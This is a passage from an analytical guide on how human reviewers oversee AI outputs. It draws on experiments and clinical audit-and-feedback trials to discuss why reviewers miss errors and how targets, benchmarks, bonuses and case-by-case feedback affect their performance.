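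The typing seems to have raised people's criterion. The effect was modest, but typing one number is a small burden. A reviewer who has to write an explanation, reopen a case or argue with a colleague has a stronger reason to let a doubtful output pass. A similar reluctance may help explain why the experts who scored teaching videos often doubted a planted error without changing their own scores.

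Feedback alone may not do much about this, because correction takes as much work after the report as before it. Clinical programmes have had some success when they also made it easier to act. *Feedback of actionable individual patient prescription data to improve asthma prescribing* describes a trial in 233 British general practices. The feedback contained individual patients' medication histories and messages about what to do, and it reduced inappropriate prescribing of inhalers. The trial tested these features together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. In a less successful programme, *Feedback GAP*, doctors received only totals, and the researchers suspect that this made higher scores seem out of reach.

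For tasks like theirs, Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct the ones the first group flags, but they didn't test this. Judges who don't have to type corrections should no longer have that reason to leave errors unflagged, though they would probably also raise some of the false alarms that the typing had discouraged.

### Trusting the AI too much

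To isolate the effect of trust, researchers need a task in which skill, time and evidence don't limit people. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) came close. In the study, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so any teacher could work out the correct score. The correct score was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5.

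When the score was too harsh and seemed to come from a colleague, the teachers' own scores were off by 1.4 points on average. The error was 0.3 points (22%) larger when the score seemed to come from an AI system. For scores that were too lenient, the source made no clear difference. The teachers therefore deferred more to the AI, but only when the score was too harsh. Most of their error had nothing to do with AI, because they made it with a colleague's score as well.

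Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. This is uncertain because teachers gave their opinions of the scorer only after grading, and they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations. Megalokonomou told Dolan that teachers' "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, 2026).

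Beck and colleagues found that, among 1,230 participants who had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. This seems to be the opposite of what Goulas and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible, because someone can distrust AI in general and still defer to it in a particular case. Beck and colleagues compared different people, whereas Goulas and colleagues changed what people believed about one score.

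Beck and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that companies need to hire sceptics. The sceptics also raised more false alarms, so they may simply have had a lower threshold for calling a figure wrong. A lower threshold improves accuracy when four in seven figures are wrong, but not when only 2% of outputs are faulty.

Deference can also pass for successful oversight. In a 2022 experiment, people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. This seemed promising for scalable oversight, which aims to let people check AI systems more capable than they are. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and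 accepted the model's answer to the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this. But the strategy would produce the same good scores without people catching any of the model's errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

Trust may also recover quickly after a failure. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed. When one successful task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is only weak evidence that the effect of a visible failure wears off.

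Clinical trials offer little guidance about trust in AI, because most gave clinicians feedback on their own decisions. A feedback report might help if it included examples of AI errors that the overseer had accepted. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail, and not just be told that AI can be wrong. Her team is developing training along these lines.

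### Why one bonus failed and another changed behaviour

If overseers accept AI errors to save effort, paying them might help. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but this had no meaningful effect on any measure of performance. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, however, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) found that payment changed behaviour a great deal.

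They start from a simple model of a rational person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. She will accept the AI's answer if:

chance the AI is right ≥ chance she is right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

An overseer can accept AI answers that are less reliable than her own without overestimating the AI. Suppose she would be right 80% of the time, earns 6p for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and would want at least 0.6p for the effort of working out an answer. She will then accept any AI answer that is at least 70% likely to be right, even when her own would be more reliable. An online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) is consistent with this. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident.

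Holstein and colleagues tested the model with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they could accept the AI's answer or choose their own. A third of the participants earned 6p for every right answer. Another third earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p if they had worked out the answer themselves. The rest earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p if they had worked out the answer themselves and the AI was not confident.

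| Payment | AI answers accepted without trying | Accuracy | Photographs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The flat bonus was too large for its purpose. With a bonus, the model raises the right-hand side of the condition to:

chance she is right + (bonus × chance she is right − effort) ÷ (reward + penalty)

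For the person in the example, this comes to 0.8 + (2.4 − 0.6) ÷ 3, or 1.4. No AI can be 140% likely to be right, so she should never accept its answer. Many participants got around this by choosing to answer for themselves and then giving the AI's answer, which earned them the bonus.

The targeted bonus worked better. It raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on photographs where people tend to do better than the AI. Overall accuracy rose by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily arise by chance between two groups of 60 people. Holstein and colleagues report this gain as significant, perhaps because of how they weighted the participants. The fall in reliance on the AI is much too large to be chance. People with the bonus also completed fewer photographs, so they got about 15 right in total, compared with about 16 without a bonus.

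The two experiments therefore disagree less than they seem to. Neither gives strong evidence that bonuses make people more accurate overall. Holstein and colleagues show that payment can persuade people to do the work themselves, which Beck and colleagues didn't measure. There are also two reasons why the payments might have had different effects:

- **The reward for effort.** With the targeted bonus, a person's own right answer earned three times as much as accepting a right answer from the AI. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one more correct judgment only slightly improved a person's chance of reaching the top 10%.
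- **The usefulness of effort.** Holstein and colleagues deliberately included photographs that people classify better than the AI. Many of the errors in the other experiment required an understanding of the rules, and Beck and colleagues think that participants may already have been doing their best.

A bonus is worth considering when overseers could catch more errors by trying harder. A company can pay for correct judgments only where it knows the right answer, which in practice often means outputs where it has planted errors itself. It would also have to count false alarms.

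### A short diagnostic procedure

A company can look for the cause by having reviewers recheck outputs in which they missed errors, removing one obstacle at a time. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure, but each step follows from the experiments above.

Suppose each of the 40 reviewers in the running example sees 15 seeded errors a month and misses six, which makes 240 misses for the team. Before revealing the answers, the company divides these cases at random into four groups of 60. It mixes them with sound outputs and returns them to the same reviewers some weeks later, in a separate test session:

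1. **No change.** Reviewers see the first group under their usual time limit and with their usual tools.
2. **Unlimited time.** For the second group, they have as long as they want and access to every source.
3. **Fault type named.** For the third group, they also learn what kind of fault to look for, such as a figure that doesn't match its source. The sound outputs carry similar prompts, so a prompt doesn't reveal that there is a fault.
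4. **Easier correction.** For the fourth group, they have all this help and can flag a fault with one click, without explaining or correcting it.

The first group is essential because reviewers will catch some errors on a second look by luck. If every fault were equally hard to spot, they would catch about 60% of the missed ones without any help. They may also try harder because they know it is a test. The company should therefore compare each group with the one before it:

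| Result | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch most errors with no change | Haste, inattention or a high criterion | Feedback, or practice with frequent errors |
| Catch rate rises with unlimited time | Lack of time or evidence | Lower workload, better access to sources |
| Catch rate rises when the fault type is named | Not knowing what to look for | Training or a checklist |
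| Catch rate rises with easier correction | Cost of correction | Simpler flagging, separate staff for corrections |
| Catch rate stays low throughout | Lack of subject knowledge, or too much trust in the AI | Expert reviewers, or a further test of trust |

Two additions cover the causes these steps can't identify. Before the test, the company can ask reviewers what share of errors they think they catch. A reviewer who guesses 90% but catches 60% doesn't know that her performance is poor, and a performance report is the natural remedy. To test reviewers' trust in the AI, the company can present some cases as a colleague's work, as Goulas et al. did, and tell reviewers the truth afterwards. If reviewers catch more errors in these cases, they probably trust the AI too much.

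Suppose reviewers catch 28 of the 60 errors in the first group, 31 in the second, 48 in the third and 50 in the fourth. With groups of this size, a difference of less than about 18 percentage points could be chance. Only the rise from 31 to 48 errors, about 28 percentage points, is clearly larger than that. These reviewers mostly don't know what to look for, so the company should teach them that before it spends money on bonuses or monthly reports.

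The company would also need to compare false alarms between the groups. If reviewers flag many more correct outputs once they know what kind of fault to look for, they may only have become more suspicious. Six missed errors are too few to show why one reviewer misses errors, so the results apply to the team unless the company combines many months of data.

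## Choosing targets and comparisons

Once a company knows which errors its reviewers miss and why, it has to decide what to compare their results with. A catch rate of 60% means little to a reviewer without a comparison, and whether she tries to improve may depend on which comparison she sees.

Researchers have seldom explained their choice. According to *Clinical performance comparators in audit and feedback*, a review of 146 trials, 88 compared recipients with other health professionals. About one in ten used the recipients' own past results, and a similar number used an explicit target. Only eight trials gave a reason. Each comparator has a different weakness:

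| Comparator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Own past results | Nobody can object that colleagues do different work | A poor performer can improve slightly and remain poor |
| Average of all peers | Easy to calculate and to reach | About half the recipients have already reached it |
| Best peers | Colleagues in the same job have achieved it | Recipients may think it unrealistic, and luck inflates it |
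| Fixed benchmark | It stays the same when the team gets better or worse | Someone has to justify the number |

A fixed benchmark can also overlook part of the problem. In 2017–19, England set general practices a target of keeping broad-spectrum drugs to 10% of their antibiotic prescriptions or less. A practice could meet the target by prescribing more of the other antibiotics. *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices* describes a trial in practices that were below 10% but still prescribed a lot of antibiotics overall. The researchers sent those practices letters about their total antibiotic prescribing rather than their broad-spectrum share.

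### Why the average is a weak target

Comparing people with their group's median gives about half of them a reason to relax, because they are already at or above it. McCleary, Desveaux and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features*, interviewed five doctors about reports on their prescribing in nursing homes and found that they tended to ease off once they were close to the comparator. Shuldiner, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Process evaluation of two large randomized controlled trials*, heard much the same from family doctors who had received feedback on antibiotics. Some were content to prescribe less than average and paid little attention to the lower target in the same letter. Showing people two comparators may let them choose the easier one.

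The choice of target also limits how much a team can gain. Suppose the catch rates of the 40 reviewers in the running example average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If everyone below 60% rose to 60% and nobody else changed, the team's catch rate would rise to 64%, or 16 more faults a month. If the better reviewers then relaxed to 60%, the gain would disappear. If everyone below 75% rose to 75%, the team would catch about 60 more faults a month than it does now. No feedback programme is likely to achieve that, but setting the target at the average rules it out.

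One compromise is to give people different comparators depending on how well they perform. *Strategies to Limit Benzodiazepine Use in Anesthesia for Older Adults* describes a programme in which anaesthesia staff who did worse than the median saw the median, and those who did better saw the level reached by the best 10%. Staff already at that level saw their scores and a message encouraging them to continue. McCleary and colleagues consider it an open question whether such tailoring works better than one high target for everyone.

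### Evidence for a higher comparator

The Cochrane review found larger effects in trials that compared recipients with top peers or a benchmark, and no significant effect from comparing them with the average of all peers. These findings come from the same meta-regression across trials that favoured individual results over team results. The reviewers adjusted for baseline performance and the number of added interventions, but researchers who calculate a benchmark may also write clearer reports or choose behaviours that are easier to change. Contrary to the reviewers' expectations, the analysis also linked repeated feedback to smaller effects, which is another reason not to read its results as cause and effect.

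Trials that randomly assign people to different kinds of feedback avoid this problem. Cochrane concludes that such trials support showing recipients some comparison with peers rather than none. The original trial of achievable benchmarks, *Improving Quality Improvement Using Achievable Benchmarks for Physician Feedback* (2001), tested one such comparison with 70 doctors in Alabama and 2,978 of their patients with diabetes. All the doctors received feedback on their own results, and half also saw a benchmark based on their top-performing peers.

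Flu vaccination rose from 40% to 58% among patients of the doctors who saw the benchmark, and from 40% to 46% among the other doctors' patients. The odds ratio was 1.57 for vaccination, and 1.33 for foot examinations and for tests of long-term blood sugar. For cholesterol and triglyceride tests, the benefit was statistically significant only after further adjustment for the doctors' characteristics. These gains are on top of ordinary feedback, so they are large by the standards of this field. But the trial was small, it ended in 1998, and vaccination started from a low base.

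McCleary and colleagues tested more directly how high the comparator should be. They randomly assigned 267 doctors in Ontario nursing homes, in groups, to receive reports comparing their prescribing of drugs that act on the brain, such as antipsychotics, with either the median or the best quarter of prescribers. After six months, they detected no difference between the two comparators. However, the trial had little chance of detecting one, because the doctors already prescribed few of these drugs and only 29% had downloaded the first report. The agency that sent the reports had ruled out a comparison with the best 10% because it feared that doctors would stop drugs their patients needed.

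The evidence for comparing people with their best-performing peers, rather than with the average, therefore comes mainly from one small trial and a pattern across many others. It is strong enough to justify preferring that comparison, but not to expect another 12-point difference.

### How to calculate an achievable benchmark

The Alabama researchers' method, known as the pared mean, has three steps:

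1. Rank the doctors by (x + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of patients who needed the treatment and x is the number who got it. This stops a doctor with a perfect record on two patients (75% after the adjustment) from outranking one who treated 45 of 50 correctly (88%).
2. Starting at the top, add doctors until together they account for at least 10% of all the patients.
3. Divide the number of patients in this group who got the treatment by the number who needed it.

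In the running example, each reviewer sees about 90 seeded errors in six months, so the team sees about 3,600. The best four reviewers see 360 of those, or 10%. If they caught 284 of the 360, the benchmark would be 79%.

Some of that 79% would be luck. If true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the four reviewers who score 79% will have a true average of about 75%. Even if all 40 reviewers had a true catch rate of 60%, the top four would score about 69%. With only ten seeded errors per reviewer, the top four would score about 85%, and the company would be asking everyone to match a result that nobody could repeat. The company can correct for this by moving the benchmark towards the team average, as it would with an individual's score. It should also leave out anyone with a high false alarm rate, or the benchmark will reflect the reviewers who flag most readily.

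### The Ontario letter trial

Schwartz, Shuldiner and colleagues (2024) tested peer comparison on a much larger scale in *Mailed feedback to primary care physicians on antibiotic prescribing*. They randomly assigned 5,097 family doctors in Ontario to receive a letter or no letter, with four receiving it for every one who did not. They sent the letter in January 2022 and again a month later. It showed the doctor's rate of antibiotic prescribing to patients aged 65 or over, the provincial median, and the rate reached by the lowest-prescribing quarter of doctors, which it labelled an achievable target. It also showed the share of the doctor's prescriptions that lasted more than seven days, with a table of recommended durations for common infections.

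Over the next six months, the doctors wrote this many prescriptions per 1,000 visits:

| Prescriptions | No letter | Letter | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All antibiotics | 59.4 | 56.0 | 5% |
| Probably unnecessary | 8.6 | 7.5 | 11% |
| Longer than seven days | 16.5 | 13.7 | 15% |
| Broad-spectrum | 28.4 | 26.0 | 6% |

The effect on total prescribing weakened over the year, from 6% in the first three months to 2% in the last three. Many doctors may never have seen the letter. When the researchers telephoned a sample, only 18 of the 59 doctors they reached confirmed receiving it. If only doctors like those 18 changed their prescribing, they reduced it by about 16%.

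The largest reduction was in long prescriptions. Shuldiner and colleagues' interviews suggest this was because the figures on duration were new to doctors and easy to act on, since patients rarely mind how long a course lasts. Doctors objected more to the figures on how often they prescribed. Some said their patients were different or that they had no time to argue. One called the target "just an arbitrary number" and asked how anyone knew that the lowest quarter were prescribing enough. Reviewers will probably resist a target less if it concerns something they can change the next day and comes with a reason for the number.

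Schwartz and colleagues tried to answer doctors' complaint that their patients are different. In half of the letters, they adjusted the comparison for the doctor's mix of patients. This didn't help, and doctors who received the adjusted figures prescribed about 1% more than those who received the raw ones (95% confidence interval 0% to 3%). The researchers suggest that the adjustment made the letter harder to follow, or encouraged doctors to think their patients were unusual. Reviewers of AI outputs will raise the same objection if some of them get harder outputs. A company can address this more simply than by adjustment if it distributes outputs and seeded errors at random.

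Schwartz and colleagues also warn that doctors are less likely to use feedback with several measures or comparators. In the nursing home trial, one doctor didn't know which drugs counted towards a combined measure. Cochrane's meta-regression found no significant effect of the number of measures, but in the randomised comparisons, feedback worked better when it helped recipients identify the most important problems and act on them. The number of figures in a report may matter less than whether the reader can tell which one to work on. A later Ontario trial, registered with ISRCTN, compares a letter about overall prescribing with a letter about a different measure.

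### Effects on work outside the target

The letter covered only patients aged 65 or over, because Ontario's public drug records are complete only for them. In *Spillover From an Intervention on Antibiotic Prescribing for Family Physicians*, Saqib, Ivers and colleagues (2025) used pharmacy data to check whether prescribing for younger patients changed too. Over the year, doctors who had received the letter wrote 7% fewer antibiotic prescriptions and 18% fewer long ones than the control group, counting patients of all ages. The reduction in all prescriptions was 9% for girls under 18, 8% for men aged 18 to 64 and 5% for women of the same age.

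The researchers planned this analysis after the trial. Their data came from a sample of pharmacies, scaled up to the whole province, and counted prescriptions but not visits, so fewer visits could look like more careful prescribing. This probably explains little of the reduction, since in the original trial, doctors who got the letter had about 2% fewer visits from older patients both before and after it. The overall figure of 7% may still be too high. When Saqib and colleagues grouped the doctors by how much they had prescribed before, the reductions were 7% for low prescribers, 3% for medium and 5% for high. Low prescribers account for few of the prescriptions, so the overall figure should be nearer 5%.

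In this case the side effect was welcome, because a doctor who learns that seven days is enough for a 70-year-old can apply the lesson to a 40-year-old. A target for reviewers might have a harmful side effect, because if they spend longer checking figures, they may spend less time checking citations. A company that sets a target for one kind of fault should keep planting the other kinds, to see whether reviewers get better or worse at catching them.

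### One-sided targets in breast screening

Screening programmes often limit the share of women whom radiologists recall for further tests, to spare healthy women worry and unnecessary procedures. Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, tested what such a limit does. Five experienced radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least two months apart. Twenty of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists could recall as many women as they liked the first time, 30 (15%) the second time and 20 (10%) the third. The table gives median results, with d′ and the criterion worked out from them:

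| Limit on recalls | Cancers caught | Healthy women recalled | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 19% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 15% | 65% | 8% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 55% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The strictest limit spared about 25 of the 180 healthy women a recall, but the radiologists missed five more of the 20 cancers. They were about as good as before at telling cancer from healthy tissue and had only become more reluctant to recall women. Another measure of this ability, the area under the ROC curve, fell from 0.84 to 0.75. But the radiologists rated their confidence only for women they recalled, so a limit left fewer ratings for calculating the area.

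Five people took part, always in the same order, and without the earlier images they would normally have. Even so, a company that gives reviewers a weekly limit on how many outputs they escalate should expect a similar result.

Dutch screening auditors use a diagram that makes this trade-off visible. Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the "positive predictive value–recall diagram" to monitor performance*, plot each group of radiologists by its recall rate and by the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer (the positive predictive value). Multiplying the two gives the number of cancers found:

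cancers found per 1,000 women = 1,000 × recall rate × share of recalls that are cancer

Since July 2016, the programme has set targets for all three. For women attending for the first time, radiologists should recall fewer than 5%, more than 14% of those recalled should have cancer, and the group should find more than seven cancers per 1,000 women.

In 2015, one group recalled only 1.1% of the women who came for repeat screening, and 54% of those recalled had cancer. That was the highest share of any group in the ten-year study, but the auditors suspected the group was missing cancers and advised it to recall more women. Its recall rate rose, and by 2019 it was finding more cancers. Another group recalled 12.4% of first-time attenders in 2014, and only 4.9% of those recalled had cancer. The auditors advised that group to recall fewer women.

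Recall rates moved in the recommended direction after 17 of 24 recommendations, though often not far enough to meet the target. The study had no control group, and groups with extreme results would tend to move back towards the average even without a recommendation. Geertse and colleagues think radiologists may also need individual feedback.

A company could draw the same diagram for reviewers by checking only the outputs they flag. These three reviewers all have a d′ of 2.0 and see faults in 2% of outputs:

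| Outputs flagged | Flags that are right | Faults found per 1,000 outputs | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 40% | 8 | 40% |
| 5.1% | 23% | 12 | 60% |
| 13.7% | 12% | 16 | 80% |

A manager who judged reviewers only by how many of their flags were right would praise the one who misses the most faults. The first three columns show the difference as long as all reviewers receive a similar mix of outputs. The company still needs seeded errors or expert re-review to fill in the last column, because the diagram can't show how many faults everyone missed.

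### A target for the reviewers

Suppose the company's tests show that reviewers mainly miss figures that don't match their source. It makes these ten of the 15 errors it plants in each reviewer's work every month. One reviewer has caught 36 of 60 in six months, or 60%. Her target could read:

> Your target for the next six months is to catch at least 75% of planted figures that don't match their source, while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of sound outputs. In the last six months you caught 36 of 60 and wrongly flagged 4% of sound outputs. Here are the 24 you missed, each with its source.

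The target catch rate of 75% is what the best four reviewers achieved after the correction for luck, assuming the same benchmark applies to this kind of fault as to faults in general. The 5% ceiling allows about 25 false alarms a month, a few more than the 20 she raises now. She can't meet both parts of the target just by flagging more. If her d′ stayed at 2.0, a catch rate of 75% would come with a false alarm rate of about 9%, or 45 false alarms a month. To reach 75% and stay within the ceiling, she has to raise her d′ for this kind of fault to about 2.3. She can study the 24 missed cases to help her improve.

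An instruction to "improve accuracy" would push her away from these targets. If she met the target for every kind of fault but used her full allowance of false alarms, she would catch a quarter more faults, yet her accuracy would fall from about 95.3% to 94.6%.

The target is ambitious. Going from 60% to 75% doubles the odds of catching an error, whereas an improvement the size of the average clinical programme's would bring her to about 69%. She may need more than one round of feedback. The company should also be careful about how it treats a near miss, because with 60 seeded errors, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 75% will score below the target more than 40% of the time. Monitors see far too few real problems to measure progress, so a company could set the same kind of target for their practice sessions.

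### Targets for raters

A target based on agreement with colleagues can damage a rater's data, because her honest opinion may differ from theirs. Suppose half of the pairs she rates are clear-cut, and 95% of raters agree on those. The other half are contested, and raters split 60 to 40. Raters who answer honestly will agree with the majority on about 78% of all pairs. If the company sets a target of 85%, they can reach it only by siding with the majority on 75% of the contested pairs, which means guessing what others will say. The company would then record a split of 75 to 25 where opinion is really 60 to 40.

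Raters can still have targets for the parts of the job where the right answer doesn't depend on opinion. A company might ask a rater to choose the better answer in 95% of planted pairs where one answer contains a plain mistake. It could also ask her to give the same verdict on most of the clear-cut pairs she sees twice. For contested pairs, the target could be to give a short reason that refers to something in the answers, whichever one she prefers. The company should not set a minimum or maximum for how often she disagrees with her colleagues, since either would give her a reason to misreport her opinion.

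## Telling overseers the right answer case by case

A reviewer with a target knows how many more faults to catch, but she still has to learn to recognise them. In most clinical trials, professionals received periodic reports. The doctor in the bronchitis example got hers up to three months after seeing her patients. With case-by-case feedback, which psychologists call outcome feedback, a person sees the right answer after each judgment. Airport screeners get it whenever a message shows that they have just found or missed a projected bomb.

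Because the answer comes while the case is fresh, a reviewer can connect it with what she saw. She might learn about the task, for example that a total can look right even though it leaves out the refunds. She might also learn how accurate she is, or when to rely on the AI, for example if its citations are nearly always sound but its totals often aren't. One well-explained mistake may be enough to teach her a new check, but measuring her accuracy takes dozens of answers, and showing how the AI's reliability varies between kinds of output takes even more.

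Single answers are a poor guide to how confident an overseer should be. In an experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. For the first 100 images, they saw the right answer after each judgment. They classified about 70% of the images correctly, yet nearly half of their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. They then practised with predictions from an AI that was right 94% of the time, and took a test without help. Only those who had seen a cautious version of the AI's probabilities became better calibrated, and their calibration error fell by about a third.

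Everyone in that experiment received the right answers at first, so it doesn't test their effect. But the researchers cite earlier studies in which outcome feedback failed to improve calibration. That makes sense because an answer is either yes or no, so it can't show whether 70% would have been a better estimate than 90%. A reviewer can learn from a report on many cases that she was right about only 80% of the outputs she felt sure of.

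### A reanalysis of 74 studies

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that case-by-case feedback helps people work with AI. They re-examined 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues. Those studies compared people alone, AI alone and people using AI on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. On average, people using AI did worse than the better of the other two.

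Berger and colleagues suspected that participants had little chance to learn. In a typical study, participants handled about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave case-by-case feedback or something close to it, and none assigned it at random.

The researchers measured the benefit of working together with Hedges' g, which apart from a small correction for sample size is:

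g = (average score of people using AI − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation of scores

If accuracy varies between participants with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.12 means that people using AI scored 1.2 points above the better of the two. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true average if the statistical model is right:

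| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Those with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Only the result for explanations without feedback clearly differs from zero. The estimated difference between studies with and without feedback was 0.34 overall (−0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 among studies where the AI explained its answers (0 to 0.94). Where it gave no explanations, feedback made no apparent difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. Otherwise, a plausible explanation may persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

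The comparison is correlational, because researchers chose whether to give feedback and their choice may have depended on the task. Feedback is easy to give on a basketball game or a simulated baggage X-ray, and people may work better with AI on such tasks even without it. Adjusting for other features of the studies, one at a time, did not change the direction of the effect, but it can't account for differences that nobody recorded. The result for feedback with explanations comes from only four studies. However, the comparison could also understate the benefit, because most studies averaged performance over all cases, including those before people had learned anything.

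### Experiments that assigned feedback at random

Randomised experiments outside that set of 74 are less encouraging. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked 1,511 people, in two experiments, to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. Participants first made their predictions alone, then revised each one after seeing an AI's prediction. About half learned after each revision what the couple had decided. Some also saw a chart of the factors behind the AI's predictions.

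The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) ÷ (AI's prediction − first prediction)

Someone who moves from 40% to 60% when the AI's prediction is 80% scores 0.5, because they moved half of the way to it. Feedback raised this score by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced people's prediction errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the effect could have been due to chance. Explanations did not change the effect of feedback on either measure. This is evidence against the pattern Berger and colleagues found, but only ten predictions counted for each person, so people had little time to learn from the explanations.

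Feedback seems to have made people rely more on the AI without making them much better at deciding when to rely on it. Among those who saw no explanations, 57% of predictions improved after the AI's advice, with or without feedback. With feedback, the improvements were larger, cutting the error by 43% instead of 31%, but so were the declines, which raised the error by 72% instead of 62%. Relying more on the AI helped on average because it was more accurate than the participants. But a reviewer's job is to find the cases where the AI is wrong, and greater reliance could make her worse at that.

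A more recent experiment shows how this can happen. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, randomly assigned 420 students to receive or not receive the right answer after each of several reasoning questions. About half discussed the questions with an AI assistant. For the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer, and the researchers had picked a question that the student had already answered correctly with great confidence. This is how often the assistant changed the student's mind:

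| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students showed no clear sign of learning whether to trust the assistant, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. With feedback they learned quickly, which protected those whose assistant had been wrong. But those whose assistant had been reliable were misled more often than students who had received no feedback. A reviewer is in much the same position if 98% of outputs are sound, because complete and truthful feedback will teach her that the AI is nearly always right. Feedback on rare faults may also make her slower to flag them.

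The experiment was more extreme than most work because the researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, and its record was either perfect or hopeless. In an earlier experiment by the same team, where everyone received feedback, an assistant that had been right half the time still persuaded students on 80% of final questions, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. Students were unsure of their own answers to those questions, so about 40% would have switched by chance. Most AI systems have a mixed record, which is harder to learn from.

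Even when people get feedback on every case, they may not change their view of an AI's reliability much. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who each did 30 short tasks. After each task, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the estimate didn't change. Some people may have rounded away small changes, and the data included no comparison group without feedback.

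A single verdict on overall performance may also do little to change which source people prefer. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) reports an experiment with 900 people, some of whom judged series of successes and failures by an AI or a human forecaster. The researchers then told them that they had done well or badly. The news was true but varied at random. Good and bad news had similar effects on whether people stayed with the AI or the human forecaster. This feedback summed up 24 judgments, so it was closer to a performance report than to case-by-case feedback.

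### Late and unreliable answers

Berger and colleagues point out that people learn most easily when feedback is accurate and prompt, and when something they can see predicts the answer. If faulty figures in a draft report look exactly like sound ones, a reviewer can't learn which to doubt, even from perfect feedback, and can only learn to check every figure against the source.

Many professionals don't find out promptly whether they were right. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers withheld feedback to mirror workplaces where it comes late or never. Delay is worse when people make a series of decisions, because they have to work out which one caused the result.

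Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Each of the 26 players had five aircraft and decided every minute, for up to seven minutes, how to divide them between defence and attack. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players could see a running score, but each decision affected what happened later, so it was hard to tell which decision had made them lose.

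The timing of the defence affected the score most. But after a bad game, players often kept the same defensive strategy and launched their attack later, which made less difference. They had learned that something was wrong but changed the wrong decision. The study can't show that delayed feedback caused this mistake, because it had no group with immediate feedback and players had only 30 seconds for each decision.

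People who oversee AI agents could face the same difficulty. Someone who approves 30 steps of an agent's work and later hears that the project failed doesn't know which approval was a mistake. Her company would teach her more by tracing the failure to a particular step and showing her what she could have noticed there.

Answers can also be wrong. In the earlier re-review example, the expert labelled about 13 outputs as faulty, but five were sound. If the company passed on her labels as the truth, the reviewer would learn the wrong lesson from more than a third of the "faults".

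Telling a reviewer the correct answer can still mislead her if luck affected the outcome. Whether two people want a second date is partly unpredictable, so a sensible prediction will sometimes be wrong. In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues found that when following the AI had made a prediction worse, people who received feedback relied on the AI less for the next couple and made larger errors. People without feedback showed no clear change. A reviewer should therefore see several examples of a fault before she changes how much she trusts a whole kind of output.

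### Answers only for flagged outputs

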